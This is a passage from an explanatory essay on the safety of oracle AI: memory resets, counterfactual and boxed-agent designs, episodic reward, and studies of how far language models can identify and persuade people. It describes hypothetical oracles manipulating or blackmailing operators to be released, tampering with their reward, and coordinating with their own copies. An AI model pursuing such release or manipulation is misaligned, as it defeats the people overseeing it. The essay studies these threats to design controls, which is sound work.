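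People can sometimes check answers they could not have found themselves. Yudkowsky mentions in his reply that researchers needed about 30 years to establish that 20 moves are always enough to solve a Rubik's Cube. A child can check a particular solution by making the 20 moves and looking at the result. The protein is harder to check, but a laboratory could make it and examine its shape.

Those checks show whether a plan achieves its stated aim, but they reveal much less about its other effects. Turning the faces of a cube has no side effects, whereas a protein that kills a tumour might also damage the heart ten years later. To rule that out, a reviewer would have to think of checking for heart damage or wait to see whether it appeared.

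A tool could make this problem worse without any intention to deceive. Suppose a company wants the cheapest design for a chemical plant, and a thousand designs would work. A hundred of them have a hidden hazard, and the company's reviewers catch 90 of those. If the company picked at random from the 910 designs that passed, the chance of choosing a hazardous one would be about 1.1%. But suppose the ten hazardous designs that the reviewers miss are also the ten cheapest, because each leaves out an expensive safety measure whose purpose nobody understands. A tool that ranks designs by price will put those ten first, and the company will certainly build a hazardous plant. A reset would not prevent this, because the tool has no memory or goals to erase.

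Another commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* doubted that this was a new kind of risk. He imagined two rooms, one containing an oracle and the other a team of scientists, that return the same answers to scientific questions. He argued that people who misuse a discovery are responsible for it in either case, and that nobody calls the scientists' room dangerous. Someone replied that scientists who noticed a terrible side effect would mention it or drop the idea, because they have to live in the same world. An oracle might leave the side effect out because nobody had asked. The comparison also assumes that both rooms give the same answers, but the reason to build a superintelligent oracle is to get answers that no team of scientists could produce.

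Yudkowsky's preferred oracle would meet the objection by doing part of the checking itself, examining the distant effects of its answers and withholding the harmful ones. But to build it, programmers would have to teach it what people value, which is most of the work of building a friendly AI that acts for itself. He wrote that, out of respect for Bostrom's interest in the idea, he reconsidered about once a year how much safety it would add.

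Neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky discusses wiping the machine's state between questions in these essays, but their argument has fairly direct implications for resetting. Karnofsky's tool starts each calculation from a fixed set of data and has no stake in later ones, which is close to the condition a reset is meant to produce. The two men disagreed about whether a machine in that condition would be safe to consult even once.

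### Narrow questions and short answers

The 2012 paper partly addresses the problem of the single dangerous answer by restricting what people ask and what the oracle may say. It favours narrow questions whose answers people can check and whose effects they can reverse. "How should we time the traffic lights on this street?" is narrow enough to leave little room for an elaborate plan. People can check the answer by measuring queues, and if it turns out badly they can restore the old timings the next morning. "How should we end traffic congestion?" might produce an answer that leads to large changes across the country before anyone can judge it.

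Reversibility is especially valuable when people cannot check an answer in advance. A hidden fault in the traffic plan would cause a few days of delays. An equally likely fault in a plan to release a new insect into the wild would be far more serious, because nobody could collect the insects afterwards. Karnofsky also wanted this kind of feedback from tools. It works best for faults that appear quickly, and an answer that is reversible in principle can become hard to reverse once thousands of people depend on it.

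The conditions exclude many of the questions that would make an oracle worth building. A cure for a disease may meet them if doctors can test it on a few volunteers and can stop the test. Advice on avoiding a war is hard to check, and it can't be tried twice. Someone must also enforce the conditions, and the malicious owner in Karnofsky's example would not do so.

Restricting the output deals with the unverifiable plan more directly. An oracle that can only answer yes or no cannot provide a plan in one run. People have to devise the plan themselves and ask whether it will work, so they understand its steps before they begin. They can still overlook something. If engineers ask whether a new dam will hold, the oracle may truthfully answer yes even though the dam will flood a village upstream, and they will learn about the flooding only if they think to ask. People who assembled a long design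 from thousands of yes-or-no answers would also lose most of the protection, because they would again be following a plan they had not devised.

Häggström concluded that an unfriendly yes-or-no oracle might in principle still do harm across the resets, but that it is unclear whether it could in practice.

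## A third position: reward that ends with the answer

A reset limits what an oracle remembers, but an oracle can plan for the future without remembering the past. Some writers conclude that safety also requires a limit on what the oracle is rewarded for. They propose an episodic reward, which counts only what happens within one bounded run, or episode. Nothing after the episode would affect the oracle's score, so it would have no reason to plan for similar machines or anything else that comes later. The weight *w* that it gives to later benefits would be zero with or without a reset.

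Ending the reward with the answer is a form of motivational control, the area where Armstrong expected most of the progress. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* he describes the task as "reverse ethics", in which people know roughly how they want an oracle to behave and have to work back to motivations that would produce that behaviour. An episodic reward is an attractive candidate because designers mainly have to decide when the score stops changing and don't first have to settle what is good for people.

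### Two early versions

The 2012 paper contains two precursors of this idea. The first is a very high discount rate. Suppose control over the outside world is worth 10 points to an oracle, and a benefit loses half its value with each day of delay. Control that arrives after 30 days is then worth about a hundred-millionth of a point, so the oracle would sacrifice almost no accuracy to get it. But control that arrives after an hour is still worth about 9.7 points, so discounting does little to deter an oracle that can quickly persuade someone to give it control.

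Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also noticed that a short-term goal can be to act now as if pursuing a long-term one. For example, a company might score each piece of advice as soon as it arrives, by how well it would serve the company over the next 50 years. Because the reward comes at once, discounting doesn't reduce it, but the oracle has to plan 50 years ahead to earn it. The same would be true of an oracle that picked up such a goal by accident in training.

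The second precursor is calculated indifference, in which designers adjust the utility function so that the oracle expects the same score whether or not anyone reads its answer. Suppose an honest answer scores 1, while a manipulative answer scores 0.2 for accuracy but has a 30% chance of gaining control worth 10. An ordinary oracle would choose the manipulative answer, because its expected score is 0.2 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.2. The extra 3 points arise only if someone reads the answer, so designers could subtract 3 from the manipulative answer's score when it is read. That answer would then be worth 0.2 either way, and the oracle would choose the honest answer.

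A correction based on a 20% chance of gaining control instead of 30% would remove only 2 points, and the manipulative answer would still score higher, 1.2 to 1. A simpler rule would give the oracle no reward when people read its answer.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke built a design around that simpler rule in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). They assume the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, reasoning that a design safe in the hardest case will also be safe in easier ones.

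Their decision model has a single step. The oracle starts just after someone has asked a question, and chooses from a list of outputs. Most of these end the run, but at least one, labelled *e*, eventually leads people to release the oracle, which brings the highest possible reward. Any intelligent oracle will pick *e*. Operators could remove the incentive to manipulate people by always switching the oracle off, unrewarded, before anyone saw its answer, but then it would have no reason to answer well.

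The counterfactual oracle gets its incentive to answer well from a small share of answers that nobody reads:

1. Someone asks about a quantity that people can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives its answer, which a random process occasionally hides. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down immediately with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.
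4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system records it, waits for the real share price, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

In symbols, the reward is *I* × *R*, where *R* is the score for accuracy and *I* is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose erasures happen 1% of the time. The honest answer is worth 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The manipulative answer is worth 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, because it has its 30% chance of gaining control only when people read it, and by then the reward is fixed at zero. The oracle therefore answers honestly, even if control would be worth a billion.

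The honest answer would earn more at any erasure rate above zero, but the margin would depend on the rate. At 1%, the margin is only 0.008. If the shutdown failed in 0.4% of the cases where people read the answer, and the oracle then collected its ordinary reward, the manipulative answer would earn slightly more, at about 0.0147 to 0.0140. If operators erased 10% of answers, the honest answer would earn more despite the same fault, at about 0.104 to 0.032, but people would lose one answer in ten.

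Armstrong and O'Rourke use a proper scoring rule for *R*, which has its highest expected value when the oracle reports what it actually expects. Their standard example is −(*F* − *o*)², where *F* is the true value and *o* is the oracle's answer. Because the oracle gets a reward only when its answer is erased, its best answer is the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer, in which case the answer cannot influence *F*.

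This removes the incentive to ruin the bank in the earlier example, where the chance of failure was 60% without a panic. Erased answers never cause a panic, so among them a forecast of 0.99 would score about 0.61 on average and an honest forecast of 0.6 would score 0.76. People who read the honest forecast learn how likely the bank would have been to fail if they had not read it. The real risk may be higher if the forecast alarms them.

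Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a small experiment on this gap. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When an erasure occurred, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. When the prediction was public, investors and customers reacted to it, so a company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of its predicted profit. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6.

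The network learned only from erasures, and its error fell to zero on those cases but not on public predictions. By the formula for profits, once the network has learned the undisturbed profits, each public forecast is too low by 30% of the undisturbed profit, so the average squared error across the 26 companies is about 19. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on public forecasts would instead predict 10.5 for the company whose undisturbed profit is 6. That forecast would be exactly right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but partly because the forecast itself raises the company's profit.

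The experiment confirms that a simple network trained with the reward rule learns to predict the undisturbed outcome. It does not test resistance to manipulation, because the network could not plan and had no equivalent of the escape output.

#### Which questions it can answer

The automated system must be able to score an answer that nobody has acted on. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, the oracle has a reason to answer well only if someone will test the treatment even when nobody sees the answer. Forecasts of prices or rainfall are easy to score this way, but a new scientific theory can be scored only if someone can write a program that recognises a good one. The program must also resist manipulation, since only its response to the answer now affects the score.

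Armstrong and O'Rourke also forbid asking a question again after its answer has been erased. If people put the same question to a second oracle, the first may foresee this and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Forecasts could then influence outcomes again, which the erasure was meant to prevent.

In the forum discussion *Oracle paper*, someone suggested that the oracle could instead assume that all its future answers would go unread. Armstrong replied that its answers would then describe a very improbable world, in which the people asking were probably very frustrated. At an erasure rate of 1%, the chance of three erasures in a row is one in a million. He preferred to make erasures rarer, which would reduce the temptation to ask again but also reduce the honest answer's advantage.

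### When the episode lasts beyond the reading

An episodic reward can be scored after people read the answer. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, the system can only choose from a list of answers that should be safe to read. People read every answer, and the episode continues until they can judge it. If asked which of 11 companies' shares will do best next week, the oracle might get 1 point for naming the best, 0.9 for the second best, and so on down to 0 for the worst.

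This oracle gets no reward for what happens the week after next, but it can still gain by influencing the coming week. If it names a company and investors rush to buy the shares, the company may finish first because of the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this design is worst suited to questions where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. It works best when the outcome does not depend on what people hear.

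They still consider episodic reward crucial to the design, because an oracle whose reward covered many questions could give a series of individually harmless answers that were dangerous together. Two oracles could do something similar even if each were rewarded only for its own answer. Suppose people think that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can check the first half before running the second oracle, they can reward the first oracle, end its episode and continue safely.

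If the operators can judge only the complete answer, neither oracle's reward is settled until they have read all 10 bits. Each oracle could then contribute half of a message that leads people to release both. The same problem would arise if the operators reset one machine between the two halves without settling the first score.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. A person reads and judges its answers during the episode, but is sealed in a room with the machine. "Myopic" means that the agent considers only the reward for its current episode.

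An episode has a fixed number of steps. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is closed. When the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps receive a reward of zero. If 40 steps remain, the agent loses the chance to earn up to 40 points. The next episode starts only when an operator returns to start it.

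Any plan to gain power outside the room has to go through the operator, who cannot carry it out until the door opens. By then the agent's reward for that episode is complete. Outside power therefore cannot increase that reward, which is all the agent is trying to maximise. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that bring high reward. If such a system were sufficiently capable, it could get the most reward by taking control of the process that supplies it.

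BoMAI keeps the full history of its actions, observations and rewards from one episode to the next, and uses it to improve its predictions. In some early episodes a human mentor chooses the actions so that the agent can learn from them, and the probability of such episodes falls towards zero. Ord's reset, by contrast, removes the record of each run but does not fix what the oracle is trying to achieve.

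| Design | What the system keeps from earlier questions | When the reward stops | Who judges the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset after every answer | Nothing, unless people supply it again | Depends on the accuracy metric | Depends on the accuracy metric |
| Counterfactual oracle | What it learned from erased answers, if training continues | Before anyone reads the answer; an erased answer is scored later | An automated system |
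| Boxed agent | Its full history | Before the door opens | The operator in the room |

#### What the theorem proves

The argument about the room shows that outside power would not help the agent. But the agent also has to believe this, and it learns about the world from experience. Cohen and colleagues describe a mistaken belief that experience might never correct. The reward is actually whatever the operator enters, but the agent might believe it is whatever number the computer's memory eventually contains. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both accounts fit the agent's history equally well. An agent with the mistaken belief might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changed the stored number.

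They deal with this by making the agent start with a strong preference for models of the world that are limited to less memory during an episode. Memory between episodes is unlimited. A model limited to *ℓ* memory cells during an episode gets an initial weight proportional to *β* to the power of *ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. If *β* is 0.5 and the rival model needs 20 more cells than the true one, this factor alone makes its weight about a million times smaller. Because the two models fit the evidence equally well, later experience would not close the gap.

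They expect the rival model to need more memory because it has to track the outside world during the episode. The true model can treat that world as frozen until the door opens, since nothing outside can affect the current reward. Between episodes, when memory use carries no penalty, it can compute what happened outside.

Cohen and colleagues call a model "benign" if the reward it describes does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. Their safety theorem is that, as *β* approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. An agent planning with a benign model has no reason to seek power outside the room.

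The proof assumes that the true description of the world is among the models the agent considers, which requires too many models for anyone to run the algorithm. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. The argument about the room depends on its walls blocking information. The most debatable assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true one.

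As evidence for this last assumption, Cohen and colleagues found that memory use increased with the size of the environment among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks. This supports the general idea that modelling a larger system takes more memory, but it is only indirect evidence about models of a tampered reward. The researchers present it as a proof of concept.

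The theorem also does not give a number of episodes after which the agent is safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the dangerous period would be short or absent. The agent would quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward, and the mentor could ensure this with early demonstrations. The agent would need much longer to learn enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there. They admit this part is "hand-waving".

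#### Deception and threats inside the room

The operator's approval is still part of the reward, so the agent has an incentive to be convincing, and its answers will be correct only as far as the operator can tell correct answers from merely convincing ones. Cohen and colleagues do not regard such deception as dangerous, because people could discover the fault and try again. In a later episode, they could ask the agent for the best argument against a proposal, and gradually become better judges.

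This is reasonable for a mathematical proof that people can check at leisure, but less reassuring for a dam or a drug whose faults appear only after years of use. The operator would still carry a faulty design out of the room, even though the agent had no interest in what happened next.

Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator gave it high rewards, and since it does not care about that world, it would have no incentive to withdraw the threat afterwards. They give two reasons to think this is not extremely dangerous. First, the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing once he left. Second, threatening a global catastrophe would probably not be the agent's most believable option. The first reason is weaker if the operator might carry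 out the agent's plan unknowingly, a possibility they acknowledge.

### Whether designers can simply choose the reward

A participant in the *Oracle paper* discussion objected that the counterfactual design assumed an episodic objective, and asked whether this meant assuming that the AI would "play nice", since the design might stop some dangerous oracles but leave many others unhindered. Armstrong replied that designers supply the oracle's utility function, so in theory they can make it episodic. If the oracle needs training, they can make that episodic too.

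The reply is convincing for BoMAI as Cohen and colleagues define it. The agent chooses its actions by a formula that explicitly maximises reward for the current episode, so nobody has to infer its objective from its behaviour.

A trained network is different because its designers choose how to score it during training and then get whatever network results. A pupil rewarded for correct sums may come to care about arithmetic, the teacher's praise or finishing before lunch. These motives could produce the same results in class but different results when the teacher leaves the room. Armstrong's suggestion of episodic training helps only if it reliably produces a network whose goals are limited to single episodes.

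### Oracles that treat their choices as linked

*Oracle paper* raises another objection that applies even if the oracle cares only about its current episode. Suppose certain answers would make people more likely to free oracles in general, and the first oracle to be freed would release the others. A counterfactual oracle cannot be rewarded for what happens after its shutdown, but it might be freed in the few moments before then because an earlier oracle had given one of these answers.

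The oracle cannot change earlier oracles' answers, but it may think that they reasoned much as it does. Its own choice would then be evidence about theirs. Identical twins in separate rooms face a similar situation when each must decide whether to cooperate. Neither can influence the other, but each may reason that "if I cooperate, my twin probably has too".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that release before the shutdown is worth 10. The chance of release is 1% if earlier oracles gave a dangerous answer and zero if they did not. The current oracle thinks there is a 90% chance that they did if it gives a dangerous answer itself, and a 10% chance if it does not. Giving the dangerous answer then appears to be worth an extra 10 × 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.08, which is ten times the honest answer's advantage of 0.008 in the earlier example.

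An oracle that judged actions only by what they cause would not reason this way. The earlier answers are fixed, so the chance of release is the same whatever it says, and the extra 0.08 disappears. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, call this a causal oracle, and call an oracle acausal if it also counts what its choice reveals about the choices of its copies and similar systems. They argue that acausal reasoning can cancel the benefits of an episodic objective. An oracle might accept a slightly worse score on one forecast because doing so indicated that its past and future copies would make similar sacrifices to help it.

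Resetting could make this problem worse. Two runs that begin from the same state are more alike than two runs with different memories, so each is better evidence about what the other will do. The boxed agent avoids the problem in theory because its formula treats an action only as an input to the world, never as evidence about the past, but a trained oracle has no such formula.

### Whether training produces an episodic objective

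Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle that learns to make predictions from historical data, none of which includes a case where the oracle's own prediction affected the outcome. The underspecification in the essay's title is that many different objectives would therefore do equally well in training, and would lead to different behavior only when people started to use the oracle.

One objective is to make each forecast as accurate as possible without regard to the others, which is the episodic objective that designers want. Another is to maximise total accuracy over every forecast the oracle will ever make, in which case it would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions. A third is to minimise total error, which would give it a reason to discourage people from asking anything. The last two could lead an oracle to give a worse forecast now to influence which questions came later. A counterfactual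 oracle with either objective could distort its forecast of what would happen if nobody read its answer, for the same purpose.

Rubi and Johannes think training is more likely than not to produce an episodic objective when forecasts do not affect which questions come next. They add that nothing in the training process specifically pushes towards such an objective, and they know of no method that could guarantee it or test for it. One reader found this too pessimistic and thought oracles would obviously be episodic by default. The essay offers no experiment that would settle this.

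It is similarly uncertain how an oracle would choose between forecasts that would each come true if people believed them. Suppose announcing an 80% chance of some event would make the chance 80%, and announcing 30% would make it 30%. Under the accuracy metric used earlier for the bank, the first forecast has an expected score of 0.84 and the second 0.79. An oracle that maximises its score would announce 80%, even if the event were a war. An oracle that had learned to report its honest estimate would have no preference between the two. Rubi and Johannes think honest reporting may be more likely because it is simpler. Both kinds of oracle have to estimate the probabilities, but the maximiser also has to calculate which forecast to report, and that extra step doesn't improve its score in training.

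They also identify a way in which counterfactual oracles could fail even if training gave each of them the intended objective. If two companies each have one and ask about semiconductor prices, each oracle predicts what will happen when its own answer is hidden, but takes into account that people will still read the other's. Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula for company profits illustrates the problem. For the company that would have made 6 if nobody had read a forecast, the first oracle might start by predicting 6. The second predicts 7.8, because it expects people to read the first forecast. The first then revises its forecast to 8.88, the second moves to about 9.53, and so on towards 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that hiding the answers was supposed to avoid.

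The questions people ask can have the same effect within a single company. Operators who lose an important answer are likely to ask again in different words. Rubi and Johannes point out that the oracle would then learn from an outcome that its other answers on the topic had already influenced, although the training procedure treated that outcome as undisturbed.

Some kinds of training may give a model goals that extend beyond the current episode. A commenter on the essay said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers, introduces concern for later outcomes. Another commenter agreed that a network trained to imitate someone with long-term goals is unlikely to be short-sighted, and added that those goals are usually what makes the imitation useful. An adviser who plans ahead gives better advice on a ten-year project, so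 designers may have a commercial reason to train for the long-term planning that an episodic reward is meant to exclude.

Designers could also favour a longer-term objective by accident. For example, they might reward a system for each turn separately but decide which versions to keep by comparing total rewards over ten turns. On each turn, a version can give up 1 point to gain 3 points on the next. A version that always does this gives up 10 points and gains 27 within the ten turns, for a total of 17, while a version that never does it gets zero. Refusing is better by 1 point on any single turn, but designers who compare the totals will keep the version that gives up points. Resetting that version after every answer would not remove its readiness to accept less now for more later, because that readiness would be part of the saved state that the reset restores.

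## How much a single run can learn and do

An oracle can manipulate the people who question it only if it understands them well enough to know what would persuade them. If this takes several exchanges, resetting the oracle after every answer removes much of the danger, because each run ends before it has learned much. The reset helps little if the oracle can learn enough from one question to change someone's mind with one answer.

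### Where the claim about erased knowledge comes from

Sarma and Hay's remark about long-term social engineering implies that a reset erases what an oracle knows about its questioners. *An AI-in-a-box success model*, a forum post from around April 2022, says this explicitly. It recommends frequently starting a new copy of the system from the trained model, on new hardware, and says this would at least reset the system's "psychological model" of whoever is typing.

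The author is less sure that this would make it much harder for the system to write a message that could persuade almost anyone. Such a message can't exploit what the system knows about a particular person, so the author expects it to be longer than one written for that person.

This suggests combining a reset with a limit on the length of answers. Suppose it takes 2,000 words to persuade a typical guard to break a rule, but only 100 to persuade one particular guard if the message mentions his brother's illness. If operators limit answers to 500 words, the general message doesn't fit. If they also reset the oracle, it forgets that the guard mentioned the illness last week, so it can't write the short message. With a reset but no limit, the oracle could still send every guard the 2,000-word message.

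The combination works only if the oracle cannot learn about the guard again from the question it is asked. But Armstrong warns that an oracle could deduce a lot from any question. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* he adds that software could research all the relevant data and think through every response without people noticing a delay. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to how much thought goes into an answer. The oracle also keeps its background information after a reset, including anything about psychology, sales techniques and perhaps the operators.

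Armstrong suggests picturing an oracle as a committee of extremely smart and convincing people who work together perfectly at high speed, and he expects it to guess the weaknesses of each person it talks to. He assumes this ability without measuring it. Researchers have since measured how much language models can infer from people's writing, which gives some idea of how much today's systems need to read.

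### What one text reveals about its writer

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked the models to infer eight personal attributes, such as age, location and income. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time.

The researchers labelled the profiles themselves. Unlike the models, they could see the names of the forums where the comments appeared and use search engines for the harder cases. They treated their labels as correct, so the accuracy figure measures how often a model agreed with them, and the experiment could not show a model doing better than them overall. However, 51 of the labels depended on forum names, and GPT-4 worked out many of those from the comments alone. The models were also about 240 times faster.

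These profiles averaged 11 comments each, so they resemble a short conversation more than a single question. One sentence can still be enough to infer a person's location. In an example from the paper, GPT-4 names Melbourne after someone complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with the city.

Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that steered conversations to draw out personal information. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had instructions not to reveal anything private. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's guesses about location, age and sex were right 59% of the time. Resetting after every answer would largely stop this method, because the chatbot chooses each question based on earlier replies.

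By 2026, models could sometimes name the person behind a text. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used partly redacted transcripts of interviews with scientists about their use of AI. They chose 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, profiled each from a single transcript, and gave the profile to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent proposed names for 11 of the scientists, and the researchers judged nine correct, checking each by hand because they had no answer key.

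They do not claim that the agent noticed anything a skilled investigator would have missed. The main change is that the agent needs minutes and a few dollars for a search that could take a person hours. An oracle without internet access could not run such a search, but its background information might include the same scientific papers.

Writing style can reveal who wrote a text even when the content does not. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from unpublished drafts and her high school work. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), extracts of 150 words were enough each time. When Semafor's Tom Chivers tried a passage from his 2019 book, the model identified him too, although the book may have been in its training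 data. The model could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

A writer in the forum discussion *claude knows who you are* got similar results with two much less famous bloggers. The model recognised the writer from the writer's own standing instructions for the chatbot, even without the most distinctive preferences and the details that revealed a location. It recognised the other blogger from a long extract but not from much shorter ones. Of these examples, the standing instructions are the most like a question to an oracle, because the writer wrote them for a machine. All these tests are informal and involve a handful of people, so they show that recognition can happen but not how often.

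A reset would erase what an operator told the oracle yesterday. But if the oracle could recognise her from the wording of today's question, it could still use everything its background information contained about her. Operators may be unusually easy to recognise, because people who work on AI often publish their writing.

#### Where single texts mislead

Models can also misread short texts badly. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three brief exam answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. The other three scored between 23% and 35%, yet their average stated confidence ranged from 73% to 88%. They usually attributed the teenager's formal, hedged answer to an adult.

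Lee deliberately used answers that run against stereotypes, and three texts are too few to show how often models make this mistake. She also did not give the task to people, who might have been misled by the same clues. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a related mistake in which models that classify speakers sometimes labelled a speaker as a parent because the text contained "mom", even when the speaker was talking about somebody else.

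Other recent results are also mixed. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), the best model classified 78% of social media users' occupations correctly at the first of two levels of classification and 62% at the second. Direct comparisons with people are harder to find. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), a model picked which of three questions a text answered with 76% accuracy, against 60% for people, but this task involved inferring the question rather than facts about the writer. None of these experiments tested whether a model can tell from a single prompt that someone is testing it, an ability that would help an oracle behave well on special test questions.

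When Lee provided a list of ages, Fable correctly matched the 17-year-old's answer in 33 of 36 trials. Without the list, it estimated his age correctly only 26% of the time, even though Lee accepted estimates within three years. This difference matters for oracles because an oracle with five operators has the easier kind of task. It only has to tell five people apart, as long as its background information or the question reveals who they are.

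Operators could make this harder by keeping their names and writings out of the read-only module and asking someone else to reword each question. This would probably help only partly. When Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove place names and other explicit details from the Reddit comments, GPT-4's accuracy at guessing location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The remaining clues were local expressions and context. Careful rewording might remove those, but the content of a technical question can still point to the few people likely to ask it.

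### What one message can change

Recognising a person would matter less if the same message worked on almost everyone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 adults in the UK on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

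Some participants instead read a single 200-word message and could not reply. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 10.5 points relative to a control group, while its message moved them by about 7. For GPT-4o, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a message. A single message therefore had 66% to 71% of the effect of a conversation, depending on the model.

The researchers also gave some models information about the person they were talking to. The simplest version included the participant's first rating and a written explanation of it. Later versions added details such as age, education and party. Across all the methods, personalisation increased the effect by only 0.43 points on average. "Deep canvassing", in which the persuader first asks about the other person's views and listens to them, worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.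 The most effective strategy was to present a lot of facts and evidence.

These results are evidence against the idea that a reset protects people mainly by erasing what the oracle knows about them, since that knowledge added so little. But the models without personal details could still read what participants wrote during the conversation, so the 0.43 points measure the benefit of knowing more in advance. The experiment doesn't show how well a model would do if it knew nothing about the participants. The details were also fairly ordinary, and none was as useful to a manipulator as a guard's worry about his brother would be.

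Learning from conversations with other people made a bigger difference, at least for some models. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a program to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive. For two openly available models, sending the program's top choice each time raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points, more than five times the gain from personalisation. For models that large companies had already refined, the gain averaged only 0.6 points.

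An oracle could use the same method within one run by drafting many answers and sending only the most persuasive one. A reset wouldn't remove this ability, because the oracle learned it in training. This supports the forum author's doubt about messages that would persuade anyone.

#### Comparisons with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared more recent models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

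In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI models provide. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, and their sense of whether a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

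The AI's replies totaled about 1,900 words per conversation, and an oracle with no length limit could put all of them in one answer. Neither study tested a single message that long, and some people would stop reading. Even so, the comparison with a 200-word message may understate what one unrestricted answer could do.

Most of the effect faded with time. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after they had discussed political issues. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

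This is somewhat reassuring if the danger is a slow change in what people believe, but less so if an oracle needs only one person to act once. A guard who lets the oracle out can't undo that by changing his mind a month later.

### The AI-box games

Shifting a stranger's view of a policy is also different from persuading a guard to break a rule he has promised to keep. The AI-box role-plays that Yudkowsky described in 2002 are closer to the second. By Armstrong's count, Yudkowsky persuaded three of the five volunteers to let him out.

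Three successes in five games are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even that range assumes the volunteers were typical of people guarding a real oracle, who would have far more at stake.

Yudkowsky did not publish the transcripts, so nobody can check which arguments worked. The most useful detail for judging resets would be whether he relied on what he learned about each player during the game. If he did, a reset after every message might have defeated him, but it would have made no difference if he won with an argument he could have put in his first message.

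### Resetting after each answer or after each conversation

The persuaders in the 2026 study were strangers to the participants, as a reset oracle would be to its operators. The effect of more than 12 points is therefore a reasonable guide to how far a current model could shift opinions if operators reset it after each conversation but let it remember everything within one. This reset would stop the model from building on earlier conversations with the same person. How much that would reduce its influence is unknown, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave for future work whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

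Resetting after each answer would also remove the back-and-forth. If the 2025 comparison between messages and conversations carried over to oracles, this would cut the immediate effect by 29% to 34%, which is useful, but most of the influence would remain.

The reduction could be smaller in practice. People can ask an oracle several questions in a row and read a persuasive answer to each one, even if the oracle has forgotten the others. They may also include earlier answers in a new question. But resetting after each answer would be much more effective against methods that depend on following up, such as the one the chatbot used to steer people towards revealing where they lived.

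#### More capable systems

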